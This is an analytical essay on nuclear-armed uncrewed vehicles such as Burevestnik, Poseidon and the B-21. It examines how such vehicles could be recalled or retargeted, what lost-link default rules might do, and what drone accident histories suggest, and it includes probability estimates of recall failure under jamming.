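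If Gerasimov's figures are right, the missile could already fly to a target 8,000 km away after circling for about six hours. Nobody has said that Russia intends to use it this way. In October 2025 Putin told Gerasimov that the armed forces still had to work out how they might use the missile. Claims of longer range deserve suspicion. *Washington Examiner указал США на отсутствие аналогов ракете «Буревестник»*, a summary of an American newspaper article on the Russian website 72news.ru, repeats an estimate that the missile could circle the Earth a hundred times, which would take about six months of continuous flight at the speed of the October test.

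The same summary gives the missile's altitude as 50 to 100 metres. At 100 metres, the curve of the Earth hides the missile from a ground-level antenna more than about 40 km away, so an order from farther away would have to go through a satellite or an aircraft. In tests, the missile at least sends data back, and Russia has two Il-976 aircraft that track test missiles and record their data. But ballistic missiles carry radio equipment and destruct charges in tests that operational ones lack, so the test equipment is no evidence that an operational Burevestnik could receive an order.

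Aborting a Burevestnik would also be dirtier than aborting an ordinary missile, because it would come down with a reactor aboard. In August 2019 an explosion at a navy test range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen and briefly raised radiation levels. Russia never named the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik. Thomas Nilsen of the *Barents Observer*, a Norwegian news site that covers the Arctic, writes in a Russian-language article, *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* (2026), that experts believe the missile may leave a radioactive trail in flight. If so, a missile circling while leaders reconsidered would contaminate the area below, and peacetime patrols would be hard to justify even to Russia's own population.

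Putin said in May 2026 that work on both Burevestnik and Poseidon was in its final stage, according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. In late August both Il-976s were at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic archipelago where Russia tests Burevestnik. The Norwegian analyst Thord Are Iversen told the Russian investigative outlet The Insider that this might mean another test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026). A month later 72news.ru still described the launches as forthcoming. Russia has not announced that Burevestnik is in service.

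### Poseidon

Poseidon, earlier called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo 24 metres long that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to a coastal target. The War Zone's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* (2025) dates its best-known test to 28 October 2025, a week after Burevestnik's. Putin said that a submarine had launched the torpedo with a booster and that, for the first time, its reactor had then started and run for a while. He gave no distance or running time. Russia therefore claims to have demonstrated much less with Poseidon than with Burevestnik.

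Estimates of Poseidon's performance vary widely. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives a range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Il Giornale's *Khabarovsk, il sottomarino russo che può lanciare i Poseidon* puts the range above 8,000 km and the top speed at 70 knots (130 km/h), and reports warhead yield estimates from 2 to 100 megatons. Naval analyst H. I. Sutton, cited in the article, considers much of the published information exaggerated or speculative. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026) gives a possible speed of 100 knots.

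Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, travelling at 70 knots, would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, 41 hours from the Denmark Strait between Greenland and Iceland, and more than 10 hours from near Bermuda. They worry that these long journeys would make it harder to end a war. If Russia launched from the Barents Sea and agreed a ceasefire with the United States 24 hours later, the torpedo would still have 33 hours and about 4,300 km to go. If Russia could not recall it, the best it could do would be to tell the United States the route and let the US Navy hunt for it. Conventional anti-submarine weapons might not be able to reach the torpedo at a depth of 1,000 metres.

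Whether Russia can recall Poseidon is unknown, but the features that make it hard to intercept probably also make it hard to recall. Horowitz and colleagues note that a recall might fail because radio works badly under water. The very low frequency radio that navies use to reach submarines penetrates only some tens of metres of water, so a Poseidon running deep would have to come up at set times, trail an antenna near the surface or listen for sound signals. Each of these would make it easier to find. Hackers might also be able to exploit a receiver.

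The torpedo's degree of autonomy is equally uncertain. A Russian article from 2016 suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. Sutton expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes, because simple systems are reliable. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target.

According to Nilsen, Poseidon is a second-strike weapon, meant for use after an initial exchange of warheads. A submarine at sea does not have to fire within minutes of an alarm, so its commanders can wait to see whether warheads land. Russia would therefore have little reason to launch Poseidon on a false warning, but if it did, the mistake could be impossible to undo for two days.

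Only the converted submarine *Belgorod* can currently launch the Poseidon torpedo, according to Il Giornale. The first submarine designed to carry it, *Khabarovsk*, began sea trials in the White Sea on 17 August 2026, six years after it should have entered service. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons and will go to the Pacific Fleet, where a base for the weapon is being built. El Cronista reports that the submarine must still complete its tests before the navy accepts it.

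### North Korea's Haeil, and China

North Korea's state news agency announced the Haeil ("tsunami") in March 2023, describing it as an underwater drone meant to set off a radioactive wave against ships and ports. The agency said that one had travelled for 59 hours at depths of 80 to 150 metres before exploding a test warhead. In April it reported that a second version had covered 1,000 km in 71 hours on oval and figure-of-eight courses, and in January 2024 it reported a further version. South Korea's military thought the early claims were probably exaggerated.

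The Haeil's reported speed is 14 km/h, so a voyage of 500 km, roughly the distance from North Korea's east coast to the South Korean port of Busan, would take a day and a half. The looping courses show at most that the craft can follow a complicated route, and North Korea probably chose them to cover the distance without leaving its own waters. It is unknown whether the Haeil has a receiver, a working nuclear warhead or a place in North Korea's war plans.

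China displayed large uncrewed underwater craft at its military parade in September 2025. Some commentators wondered whether they were nuclear, but there is no good public evidence that they are. The parade also included the JL-1, a nuclear ballistic missile launched from a crewed bomber. After release, it poses the same recall problem as any other ballistic missile.

### The B-21 bomber

The B-21 Raider is a stealth bomber that the US Air Force is buying to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. From early on, officials described it as "optionally manned". This and its nuclear role have led people to ask whether the Air Force might one day use it to carry nuclear weapons without a crew.

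For more than a decade, Air Force officials have been wary of arming uncrewed aircraft with nuclear weapons. The service's 2013 plan for remotely piloted aircraft, quoted by Horowitz and colleagues, said that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that the Air Force might not consider it even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, said the service was planning on a crewed B-21. "I like the man in the loop," he added, particularly for a bomber with a nuclear mission.

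Rand said that the B-21 was planned to have a crew when carrying nuclear weapons and that he preferred this. Depp and Scharre take him to mean that it would always have one, which is stronger than what he said. They note that his view was not official policy, and they wanted the Pentagon to adopt one.

*What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?*, in Popular Science, cites a senior defense official who gave a more practical reason for keeping pilots aboard when the aircraft was still called the Long Range Strike Bomber. He said that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to. The article adds that the United States tried to build an uncrewed nuclear bomber early in the Cold War and gave up largely because remote piloting was too difficult. Remote piloting has improved greatly since then, but the official's point still holds, because a pilot on board can land an aircraft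 after its radio has failed.

The Air Force has confirmed that two pilots will fly the B-21. According to Airforce Technology, it said that two pilots best suited the aircraft's "mission profile", and it offered pilot training to some of the officers who operate weapons and sensors on older bombers. Two is the minimum crew that satisfies the rule that nobody can release a nuclear weapon alone. The announcement dealt with staffing and did not rule out uncrewed nuclear missions. New Atlas' *B-21 Raider stealth bomber aces major milestone* reports that flying the aircraft uncrewed remains an option for future missions.

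A B-21 released a weapon for the first time in the first week of November 2026, in a test from Edwards Air Force Base, California. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Air Force announced the test on 13 November and said only that the weapon was conventional. Two test aircraft are known to be flying, and the first operational one should reach Ellsworth Air Force Base, South Dakota, in 2027. The test provided no evidence about nuclear weapons or uncrewed flight.

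A crewed B-21 may be easier to stop than a B-52, which now carries only cruise missiles on nuclear missions. The B-21 can carry both long-range missiles and bombs for close attack, and a crew carrying bombs could turn back until shortly before reaching the target. An uncrewed version could keep that advantage only while its radio link worked.

### Why a government would want to do without a crew

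Horowitz and colleagues list several reasons why a government might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. They mostly infer what governments might want, because few officials have publicly argued for such weapons. A Russian air force general did raise the possibility in 2012, saying that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

The simplest reason for using uncrewed nuclear aircraft is endurance. Crew fatigue doesn't limit their flights, so if they can refuel in the air, the limits are engine lubricants and wear. Horowitz and colleagues mention that the longest refuelled flight on record lasted 64 days. Two men made it in a Cessna light aircraft in 1958, so it shows how long an engine can run but offers little guidance on nuclear patrols. Aircraft that stay up for days could also wait nearer their targets. A president would then have less flying time in which to call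 off an attack, although the aircraft might already have been airborne for days.

Fear of being unable to retaliate after a first strike may be a stronger motive. Horowitz and colleagues expect the governments that worry most about this to accept the riskiest kinds of automation. Russia fits that description in part, since Putin presented Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences. But Horowitz and colleagues think Poseidon adds little to Russia's security. A torpedo can destroy a port but cannot reach missile silos or command bunkers far inland, so Russian leaders would still worry about their own missiles. They think a similar torpedo could add more to the deterrent of a country whose enemies' main targets lie near the coast. North Korea may be one such country, because Busan and many of Japan's largest cities are on the sea.

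This motive could reduce the risk of mistaken use as well as increase it. Leaders who are sure they can retaliate later have less reason to launch on a warning, and an uncrewed vehicle that is hard to find might give them that confidence. A vehicle held in reserve could have this effect even if it could never be recalled. But if leaders planned to send it out at the first alarm, they would need a way to recall it, as with the bombers of 1958.

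Governments might also send uncrewed aircraft towards an enemy as a signal and bring them back when the crisis eased. SAC expected its circling bombers to serve as such a signal. The Soviet objection to those flights would apply again, and may be stronger without a crew. Horowitz and colleagues, discussing automated retaliation, observe that a government can hardly demonstrate before a crisis what its software will do. The same would be true of software meant to bring an aircraft home, so the enemy would have to trust that it would work.

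Some governments might want to depend on fewer people. A ruler who fears a coup could use automation to keep nuclear forces in the hands of a small trusted group. That protects against disloyal officers, but it also removes people who might have refused an order or noticed that it was forged. A poorer country might choose drones because they could cost less than crewed bombers and fly further. But cheap drones are also easier to shoot down, so the saving might bring little benefit.

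### Losing control, and being hacked

Horowitz and colleagues warn that a technical fault, or conditions the designers did not expect, could make a government lose control of a vehicle it has sent out but not yet decided to use. The government might lose the weapon or cause a diplomatic crisis, and at worst the other side might mistake the stray vehicle for an attack. Horowitz and colleagues also describe a case they consider less likely, in which a third country or group hacks the vehicle and uses it to attack someone else, leading two nuclear powers to go to war over an attack that neither made.

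Depp and Scharre's main example is an American RQ-170 stealth drone that ended up in Iranian hands in 2011. They write that its American operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan, but according to Popular Science, Iran probably jammed its communications and fed it false coordinates. The difference matters for a nuclear vehicle because an aircraft that has only lost contact can follow a plan for getting home, while one with false coordinates may carry out the plan correctly and land at the wrong airfield. Depp and Scharre also describe a small drone that flew more than 600 miles to Denver in 2017 after the US Army lost contact with it in southern Arizona.

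These two drone cases show that a nuclear vehicle could go astray, but they are poor evidence of how often one would, because neither drone had the safeguards that a government would demand for a nuclear weapon. Crewed aircraft have lost nuclear weapons too, as at Goldsboro and Palomares, and there have not been enough flights of both kinds to compare the rates. Capture would be a particular problem for uncrewed aircraft. A crew running out of fuel can choose a friendly airfield or crash into the sea, but a spoofed uncrewed aircraft may deliver an intact bomb to an enemy, who would then have only the weapon's lock to defeat.

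Depp and Scharre conclude that humans must keep direct physical control of nuclear weapons until the decision to strike. They want the Pentagon to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on recoverable uncrewed aircraft or underwater craft, and hope other nuclear powers will follow. Later American statements have mostly been consistent with this position, including McGuire's support in 2026 for a rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. Russia has continued testing uncrewed nuclear vehicles, which supports the warning by Horowitz and colleagues that other countries might not share American reluctance.

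Depp and Scharre's rule about recoverable vehicles would leave a gap. They cite Poseidon as a concern because Russia could in principle send it on patrol, but no one has shown that it is recoverable. Read literally, their rule would not cover a torpedo or a nuclear-powered missile that waits for days and then either attacks or sinks. It would also permit the AGM-86B, which is reasonable because a bomber crew releases it only after the decision to strike. A better rule would apply to any vehicle that can be launched before that decision. It would require a reliable way for the vehicle to receive an order not to strike, and a safe way to end its mission if it receives no message.

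## Deciding what an uncrewed vehicle does when contact is lost

Bomber crews in 1958 knew before take-off what to do if their radios went quiet. An uncrewed vehicle also needs an instruction for losing radio contact, which drone operators call a lost link. Engineers have to write that instruction before they know why contact will fail. Whatever the cause, the vehicle receives no messages, which is also what happens when headquarters has nothing to send.

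Headquarters can rule out the last possibility by transmitting at fixed intervals, as SAC did for the B-52s it kept in the air in 1958. Small drones use a short regular signal called a heartbeat. *DesCert* (2022), a research report on designing aircraft software that regulators can certify, sets out what a drone should do after three seconds without a heartbeat. It flies to a holding point, circles or hovers there and briefly tries to reconnect. If that fails, it returns to its launch site. If it succeeds, it continues the mission, but after three interruptions it returns even if it has reconnected. On a nuclear vehicle, that last rule would let an enemy end the mission with three short bursts of jamming.

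Designers of a nuclear vehicle would probably measure the loss of contact in minutes or hours, but they would still have to choose whether the vehicle returns, waits, destroys itself or proceeds.

### Return, wait, self-destruct or proceed

Returning does the least harm after a false alarm, because the owner gets back both the vehicle and its warhead. An aircraft needs enough fuel to get home, working navigation and a usable runway. Fuel is less of a constraint for a reactor-powered underwater craft, but it may spend days on the way back without anyone knowing where it is. It then has to enter a harbour, or stop outside one until a team can make the warhead safe.

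A returning vehicle is less dangerous to others if they know its route. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, published by NASA, simulated uncrewed aircraft that had lost their link and were flying set approaches to Fort Worth Alliance Airport in Texas, among the recorded tracks of about 4,700 real flights, and counted how many aircraft each uncrewed one came too close to. To avoid alarming its opponents, a government could tell them which route a nuclear-armed aircraft would fly home, but that would also tell them where to intercept it.

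Waiting gives the link time to recover. An aircraft can circle until it has just enough fuel to get home, and an underwater craft might lie still for weeks. But the fuel or battery eventually runs down, and the vehicle then has to do something else. An armed craft lying off a foreign port may also look like the start of an attack.

Self-destruction suits a vehicle that cannot return, such as a cruise missile. It keeps an intact warhead out of enemy hands, but it can scatter plutonium, as the crash at Thule did without a nuclear explosion. An underwater craft could flood itself and sink, which would scatter less but leave a warhead on the seabed where someone could find it. The owner would also lose a vehicle whenever a radio fault lasted too long, and might therefore set a very long delay before the vehicle destroys or sinks itself.

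Civil designers combine these responses. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (2021) proposes that a drone over a city should hover during a temporary loss of outside services and return to base if it permanently loses communication. If it can no longer navigate but can still steer, it makes an emergency landing. If that is also unsafe, it stops its engines and opens a parachute. A nuclear-armed aircraft could not safely make the same emergency landing, because strangers might reach the bomb before its owner did.

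If a vehicle proceeds with its mission after losing contact, the enemy cannot prevent retaliation by destroying a command post. The vehicle also needs no fuel for a return journey. Proceeding is often sensible on harmless missions such as surveys. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a language model directs a drone through an intermediary program. In one test, the researchers shut down the model's side of the connection in the middle of a survey. The intermediary kept the mission going for 243 seconds with no controller connected, and the drone completed four more items on its list before a new controller took over. An attack should continue after contact is lost only if the decision to carry it out was final.

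Silence is weaker evidence of lost contact for an underwater craft than for an aircraft, because a craft running deep receives nothing between its scheduled listening times even when everything is working. Its designers would have to make the lost-contact rule apply only after the craft had missed a message at one or more of those times.

A vehicle that receives no message can either return or end its mission by default, or proceed to its target by default. The rule can also change between stages of a mission. SAC's bombers returned by default until they received the go code, and proceeded by default afterwards.

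### Messages that reach 95 vehicles in 100

Suppose a government launches 100 uncrewed vehicles in response to an alarm, and any message it sends has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each vehicle, independently of the others. The 95 per cent figure is based on SAC's 1958 test, but the example is only an illustration.

Under return by default, the government sends nothing if the alarm proves false, and all 100 vehicles turn back without attacking. If the attack is real, the government sends the go code, which reaches 95 vehicles on average. The other five return with their warheads.

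Under proceed by default, the government has to send a recall after a false alarm, and the recall misses five vehicles on average. The chance that all 100 receive it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.006. The chance that at least one vehicle attacks is therefore 99.4 per cent. In general, if the recall fails to reach a vehicle with probability *q*:

chance that at least one attacks = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰

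The chance is 63 per cent if the recall fails once in 100 times and 9.5 per cent if it fails once in 1,000 times. It drops just below 1 per cent only when the recall fails about once in 10,000 times.

Repeating the recall message makes up for random transmission failures but not for a dead receiver, which misses every attempt. If each attempt has an independent 95 per cent chance of success, three attempts all fail about once in 8,000 times, and the chance that at least one of 100 vehicles attacks falls to 1.2 per cent. A fourth attempt brings it below 0.1 per cent. But if one vehicle in 1,000 has a dead receiver, the chance cannot fall below about 9.5 per cent, however often the government repeats the recall. Designers could program a vehicle to turn back when it stopped hearing routine messages, but that would be a return-by-default rule.

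The table shows the average result for each rule with 100 vehicles and the same 95 per cent, assuming the government sends a recall after a false alarm wherever the rule requires one.

| Rule when no message arrives | Alarm proves false | Government orders the attack | Enemy jams every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 return | 95 attack, 5 return | 100 return |
| Wait, then return | 100 return, some of them late | At least 95 attack, the rest return | 100 return, unless the jamming stops in time |
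| Self-destruct | 95 return, 5 destroy themselves | 95 attack, 5 destroy themselves | 100 destroy themselves |
| Proceed | 95 return, 5 attack | 100 attack | 100 attack |

### When every vehicle misses the same message

The 99.4 per cent figure assumes that each radio fails independently, but in a war many would probably fail together. Suppose instead that jamming blocks every radio on one occasion in 20 and all of them work perfectly on the rest. Each vehicle still misses a message 5 per cent of the time. If the force proceeds by default, the chance of an attack after a false alarm falls from 99.4 to 5 per cent, but that attack would involve all 100 vehicles. If it returns by default, the same jamming would cancel a real attack on one occasion in 20.

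An enemy would want a recall to get through, but it may jam one without knowing it. If its officers see 100 vehicles approaching and detect coded signals they cannot read, they may well jam all the signals, including the recall.

A fault in shared software would also affect every vehicle at once. Returning by default does not protect against a program that mistakes noise for a go code or skips the turn-back instruction. If the chance of such a fault is one in 1,000, the chance that all 100 vehicles continue is also one in 1,000, however good the radio is.

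Designers can reduce that risk with a permissive action link, a lock on the warhead whose code the government sends only after deciding to attack. If the lock also had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and the two faults were independent, both would occur about once in a million times. A proceed-by-default vehicle cannot have this protection because it has to be able to attack without hearing from anyone. Its owner must unlock the warhead before launch or store the code on board.

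### Why contact is hard to keep

An enemy can locate a radio transmitter by listening for it, so the crew of a stealth aircraft transmits as little as possible, and an uncrewed one would have to do the same. It could still receive orders, but its controllers would not know whether they had arrived. After a false alarm, this matters little if vehicles return by default, since they are all coming home anyway. If they proceed by default, the government could wait hours to learn whether its recall had worked, and meanwhile could not tell the target country how many vehicles were still coming or where to look for them.

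Seawater weakens radio waves very quickly because it conducts electricity. A signal falls to 37 per cent of its strength over a distance of roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of its frequency in hertz. That distance is 2.5 cm at 100 million hertz, in the FM radio band, and 1.8 metres at the 20,000 hertz or so that navies use to reach submarines. At a depth of 20 metres, a 20,000-hertz signal is about 75,000 times weaker than just below the surface. The US Navy once used a 76-hertz transmitter, which increased the distance to 29 metres, but it needed antenna lines tens of kilometres long and took minutes to send a few letters. Even that signal would be about a million billion times weaker at 1,000 metres, the maximum depth that Nilsen gives for Poseidon.

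Sound carries much further and travels through seawater at about 1.5 km a second, so a signal could cover 4,000 km in 45 minutes, soon enough to reach a craft with two days still to run. The owner would need powerful underwater loudspeakers that had survived until then, and the craft would have to pick out a faint coded sound from the noise of the ocean.

Long-distance radio also depends on relays such as satellites, ground stations and aircraft, all of which an enemy might attack early in a war. Relays can also fail in peacetime, as the station in Colorado did in 1961. Using several kinds of link at once helps. In *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* (2024), the avionics company uAvionix described its own trials in difficult terrain. None of the three types of link it used covered all the ground, but together, with automatic switching, they gave a highly reliable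 connection. Nobody was trying to break the links in these trials.

### How jamming pushes a government towards proceeding

If uncrewed vehicles return by default when they lose contact, an enemy could turn them back by jamming alone, as it could have done with SAC's bombers. Air defences have to find and hit each aircraft, but a jammer needs only to cover the frequencies in use around the turn-back points. A government that relies on such vehicles for retaliation will worry about this and may conclude that they should continue unless told to stop. Horowitz and colleagues warn, however, that automated systems may leave leaders with fewer options for managing a crisis.

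The strength of the pressure depends on what other nuclear forces the government has. An enemy that turned back American uncrewed aircraft would still face the missiles on US submarines. A country with only a few aircraft and no submarines at sea might feel that it could not risk losing the message. It could move its turn-back points out of range of enemy jammers or add other kinds of radio link, but both are expensive, while changing the software default costs almost nothing.

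A compromise is to delay the switch from one rule to the other. An underwater craft, for example, could go on to attack only after several days without contact. If its owner sent one message a day, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of arriving, the chance of the craft missing five in a row would be about one in three million. But the craft would also miss all five if its receiver were faulty or the transmitter at home had closed for repairs. The delay protects against the chance loss of individual messages, which is the least worrying cause of a long silence.

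Designers could instead require a second confirmation. An aircraft would need the go code at its turn-back point and another message an hour before reaching its target, and would go home if either failed to arrive. The government could then stop an attack it had ordered by mistake by withholding the second message. If each message had a 95 per cent chance of arriving, about 90 of 100 aircraft would carry out a real attack, compared with 95 if only one message were required. That reduction seems acceptable for a government with plenty of other weapons. But the second message would have to reach aircraft much closer to the enemy, where jamming is likely to be strongest.

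### When vehicles did not do what they were told

On 5 December 1956 the United States lost control of a Snark missile during a test flight. The Snark, the country's first long-range cruise missile, was a nuclear-capable uncrewed aircraft weighing 48,000 pounds (about 22 tonnes). This one was supposed to fly from Cape Canaveral, Florida, to the area of Puerto Rico and back, as three earlier Snarks had done on similar flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day They Lost the Snark* (2004) recounts that it drifted eight miles to the right for every 100 miles it flew and then stopped responding to steering commands. The safety officer on Mayaguana, in the Bahamas, sent the signal to destroy it, and stations further along the route tried too, all without effect. Staff on St Lucia later described four technicians taking turns at the console to send the destruct signals. Fighters took off from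 Puerto Rico too late to catch the missile, which was last seen off Venezuela heading for the Amazon.

The Air Force traced the failure of the destruct system to low voltage. The system was meant to switch to an emergency battery if the main circuit's voltage fell, but by then the circuit had too little voltage to make the switch. Engineers gave later Snarks a second power circuit, and SAC put the missile on alert in March 1960.

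Software caused a similar surprise on 2 August 2010. The US Navy was testing a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland, when operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter was programmed to return to base, but according to FlightGlobal (2010) it flew 32 km in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operator regained control by switching to another control station. IEEE Spectrum reported that this happened after about half an hour and that fighters were nearly sent to intercept the helicopter. In CBS News's *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, a Navy spokesman said it was about 40 miles from the capital. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had allowed the aircraft not to follow its programmed procedures.

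When the default fails and nobody can restore the link, the owner's last resort may be to shoot the vehicle down. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* gives the official account of a case on 13 September 2009. Controllers lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, on a combat mission, and its course would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote northern area, where it hit a mountainside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010), citing a newspaper report on leaked Pentagon documents, adds that an F-15E fighter crew used a missile as the drone approached Tajikistan, after repeated attempts to regain control. The Air Force could do this because it had fighters at Bagram, within reach of the drone. It would not have this option with a stealth aircraft that it could not see on radar, or with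 one already over enemy territory.

### Obeying an out-of-date instruction

An aircraft can crash even when its lost-link program works as designed. On 6 May 2017 a Reaper was about to land after its remote mission crew had handed control to a local landing crew. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation*, another Reaper on the ground was transmitting at high power and drowned out the signal that showed the landing crew what their aircraft was doing. They followed procedure and cut the command link as well, so that the aircraft would fly its emergency route. But they had tried and failed to load a new route after the handover, so the aircraft still held the mission crew's route. It flew away from the airfield with its transmitters switched off. It did not have enough fuel to fly the whole route and get home, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after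 the first loss of signal.

The episode did not require anyone to be reckless. The landing crew had also shut down the satellite equipment early, which was common practice, and this left the mission crew unable to take the aircraft back. The episode would worry someone planning nuclear patrols, because return by default works only if the stored route home is still usable. An air base on that route could close or come under attack during a flight that lasted days.

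The right default action can also change within seconds. In August 2023 another Reaper lost its link three seconds after touching down, and according to the U.S. Air Force its software switched to a mode meant for links lost at high speed and set the engine automatically. The accident cost $21.5 million. In September 2020 a Reaper on a runway in Kuwait lost its link because another crew was trying to launch a second drone on the same frequency. The Reaper turned off the runway and suffered catastrophic damage, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*.

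Some aircraft have disappeared after losing their link. A Predator, an older armed drone, lost its link on 4 September 2017, about 16 hours into a mission and one minute after a new crew had sat down. It should have flown its preset route, but radar controllers and a nearby fighter searched along that route without finding it. Investigators could not establish why the link had failed or where the aircraft had gone, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. Another Predator disappeared over the Afghan theatre in May 2009 after losing its return link, as Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) records.

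An accident the previous month, in August 2017, may explain how this can happen. A Predator crew was still trying to restore a lost link when radar controllers told them the aircraft had crashed. According to the U.S. Air Force, the manufacturer thought the most likely cause was the failure of one module in the flight controls. A lost link can be the first sign that the whole aircraft is failing, in which case no rule for what it should do next will help.

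### Flying accurately to the wrong place

During 2026, Ukrainian attack drones aimed at Russian ports and other targets repeatedly entered NATO countries. Early on 25 March, one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine was attacking that night. The commander of Estonia's forces told reporters that the drone had almost certainly carried explosives. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reported that officials and analysts thought Russian jamming and spoofing were a likely cause of the incursions. Jamming blocks satellite navigation signals, and spoofing replaces them with false ones. Small navigation errors can also grow over flights of up to 1,000 km.

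By early December, Estonia's defence minister had counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones into Estonian airspace on 12 days, and six drones had come down on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He said the causes might include mistakes in setting the drones' routes. Ukrainian officials told the Kyiv Independent that Russia was redirecting the drones on purpose (*How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies*, 2026). In Latvia, a drone that crashed near an oil depot set off a political crisis, and the prime minister announced her resignation. In November, NATO scrambled jets after at least four more drones strayed, according to Sytas and Golubkova's *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

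A lost signal is easier to handle than a false one. In *DesCert*, a drone that loses satellite navigation pauses for five seconds, returns to its last completed waypoint using only its motion sensors, and lands. A spoofed drone still receives a signal, so it may never trigger this rule. Spoofing could also lead a nuclear vehicle astray on its way home, as may have happened to the RQ-170 that ended up in Iran. Motion sensors cannot be jammed, so they would provide a check on the satellite position, but their errors grow over a long flight.

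### What the other side knows

On 28 December 1984 the Soviet navy launched a missile during target practice in the Barents Sea that flew across Norwegian territory and crashed in Lake Inari, in northern Finland. According to TIME, Norwegian radar tracked it over the border. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scandinavia forgives Soviets and forgets stray missile* says that the Finnish government knew nothing for four days, although Torikka (2019), in *The story about how a Soviet missile strayed into Lake Inari*, writes that Finnish air surveillance had noticed something. Norway made the incident public in early January. A reindeer herder found a piece of plastic on the ice at the end of January, and divers then recovered the wreck.

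Accounts still differ on what it was. Press reports called it a cruise missile, and so does Finland 100's *Important dates*, an official chronology. Finnish officers said it was an old, unarmed target missile from 1971–72, not a cruise missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). The Soviet Union apologized within hours of Norway and Finland asking for an explanation, and later paid for the search.

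It took more than a month to find out what had landed. Norway and Finland could wait that long because there was no crisis and nothing had exploded. In a nuclear crisis, officers watching an unexplained missile cross their border would have only minutes to work out what it was.

On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. It landed about 125 km inside the country and damaged a wall, but no casualties were reported. An inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedure, and India dismissed them, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022) reports. The BrahMos flies at nearly three times the speed of sound, so it would have crossed that distance in two or three minutes. A rule for lost contact would not have helped, because the missile was flying as cruise missiles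 normally do after launch. A destruct signal might have worked if somebody had sent it almost at once.

### How far accident figures can be trusted

The Reaper has the best published record of any large armed drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off* (2025) gives an average of 7.2 serious accidents a year between the 2015 and 2021 fiscal years, with four to five aircraft destroyed annually. An accident counts as serious if it costs at least $2.5 million, destroys an aircraft, or kills or permanently disables someone. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* reports only four such accidents in 292,000 flying hours in the 2017 fiscal year, or 1.4 per 100,000 hours, and lists lost links among the main causes. At that rate, if 100 nuclear drones each flew for 20 hours, there would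 be about a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident among them.

The accident rate is weak evidence of how a drone behaves when contact fails. It leaves out every lost link that ended with a safe return, so it does not measure what share of aircraft followed their instructions. Most Reaper hours were also flown where no capable enemy was trying to jam the aircraft. A government would surely spend more on duplicate receivers, power supplies and computers for a nuclear vehicle than the Air Force spent on them for the Predator, which cost about $4 million.

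The individual accidents are better evidence because they show ways of failing that designers had overlooked, and extra spending does not guarantee that designers will foresee the next one. A nuclear fleet would also fly much less than Reapers do, so rare faults would take longer to appear. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours in total by the month when one turned the wrong way.

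Testing could not easily show that a vehicle that proceeds by default can be recalled reliably. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a recall fails less than once in 10,000 times, engineers would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself 30,000 times is about 0.05. The result would mean little unless those attempts took place under wartime jamming. A vehicle that returns by default is easier to test for the period before it receives a go code, because engineers can repeatedly switch off its radio and see whether it turns round.

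## Changing or cancelling the target by radio

The owner of a vehicle that still receives messages can recall it, let it continue or send it a new aim point. A new aim point may spare a city or destroy one that nobody with authority chose. Governments' longest experience of changing targets is with missiles still in their silos.

### Retargeting a missile in its silo

Technicians had to turn the first version of the Minuteman missile to give it a new target. Its guidance system took its bearings from an instrument in the silo aligned exactly with north, according to Adkins, an Air Force officer, in *ICBM Command and Control*. SAC headquarters prepared a tape of target data, and a team took it to the silo and installed it, which could take 16 to 24 hours. Retargeting the whole force took 45 days, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*.

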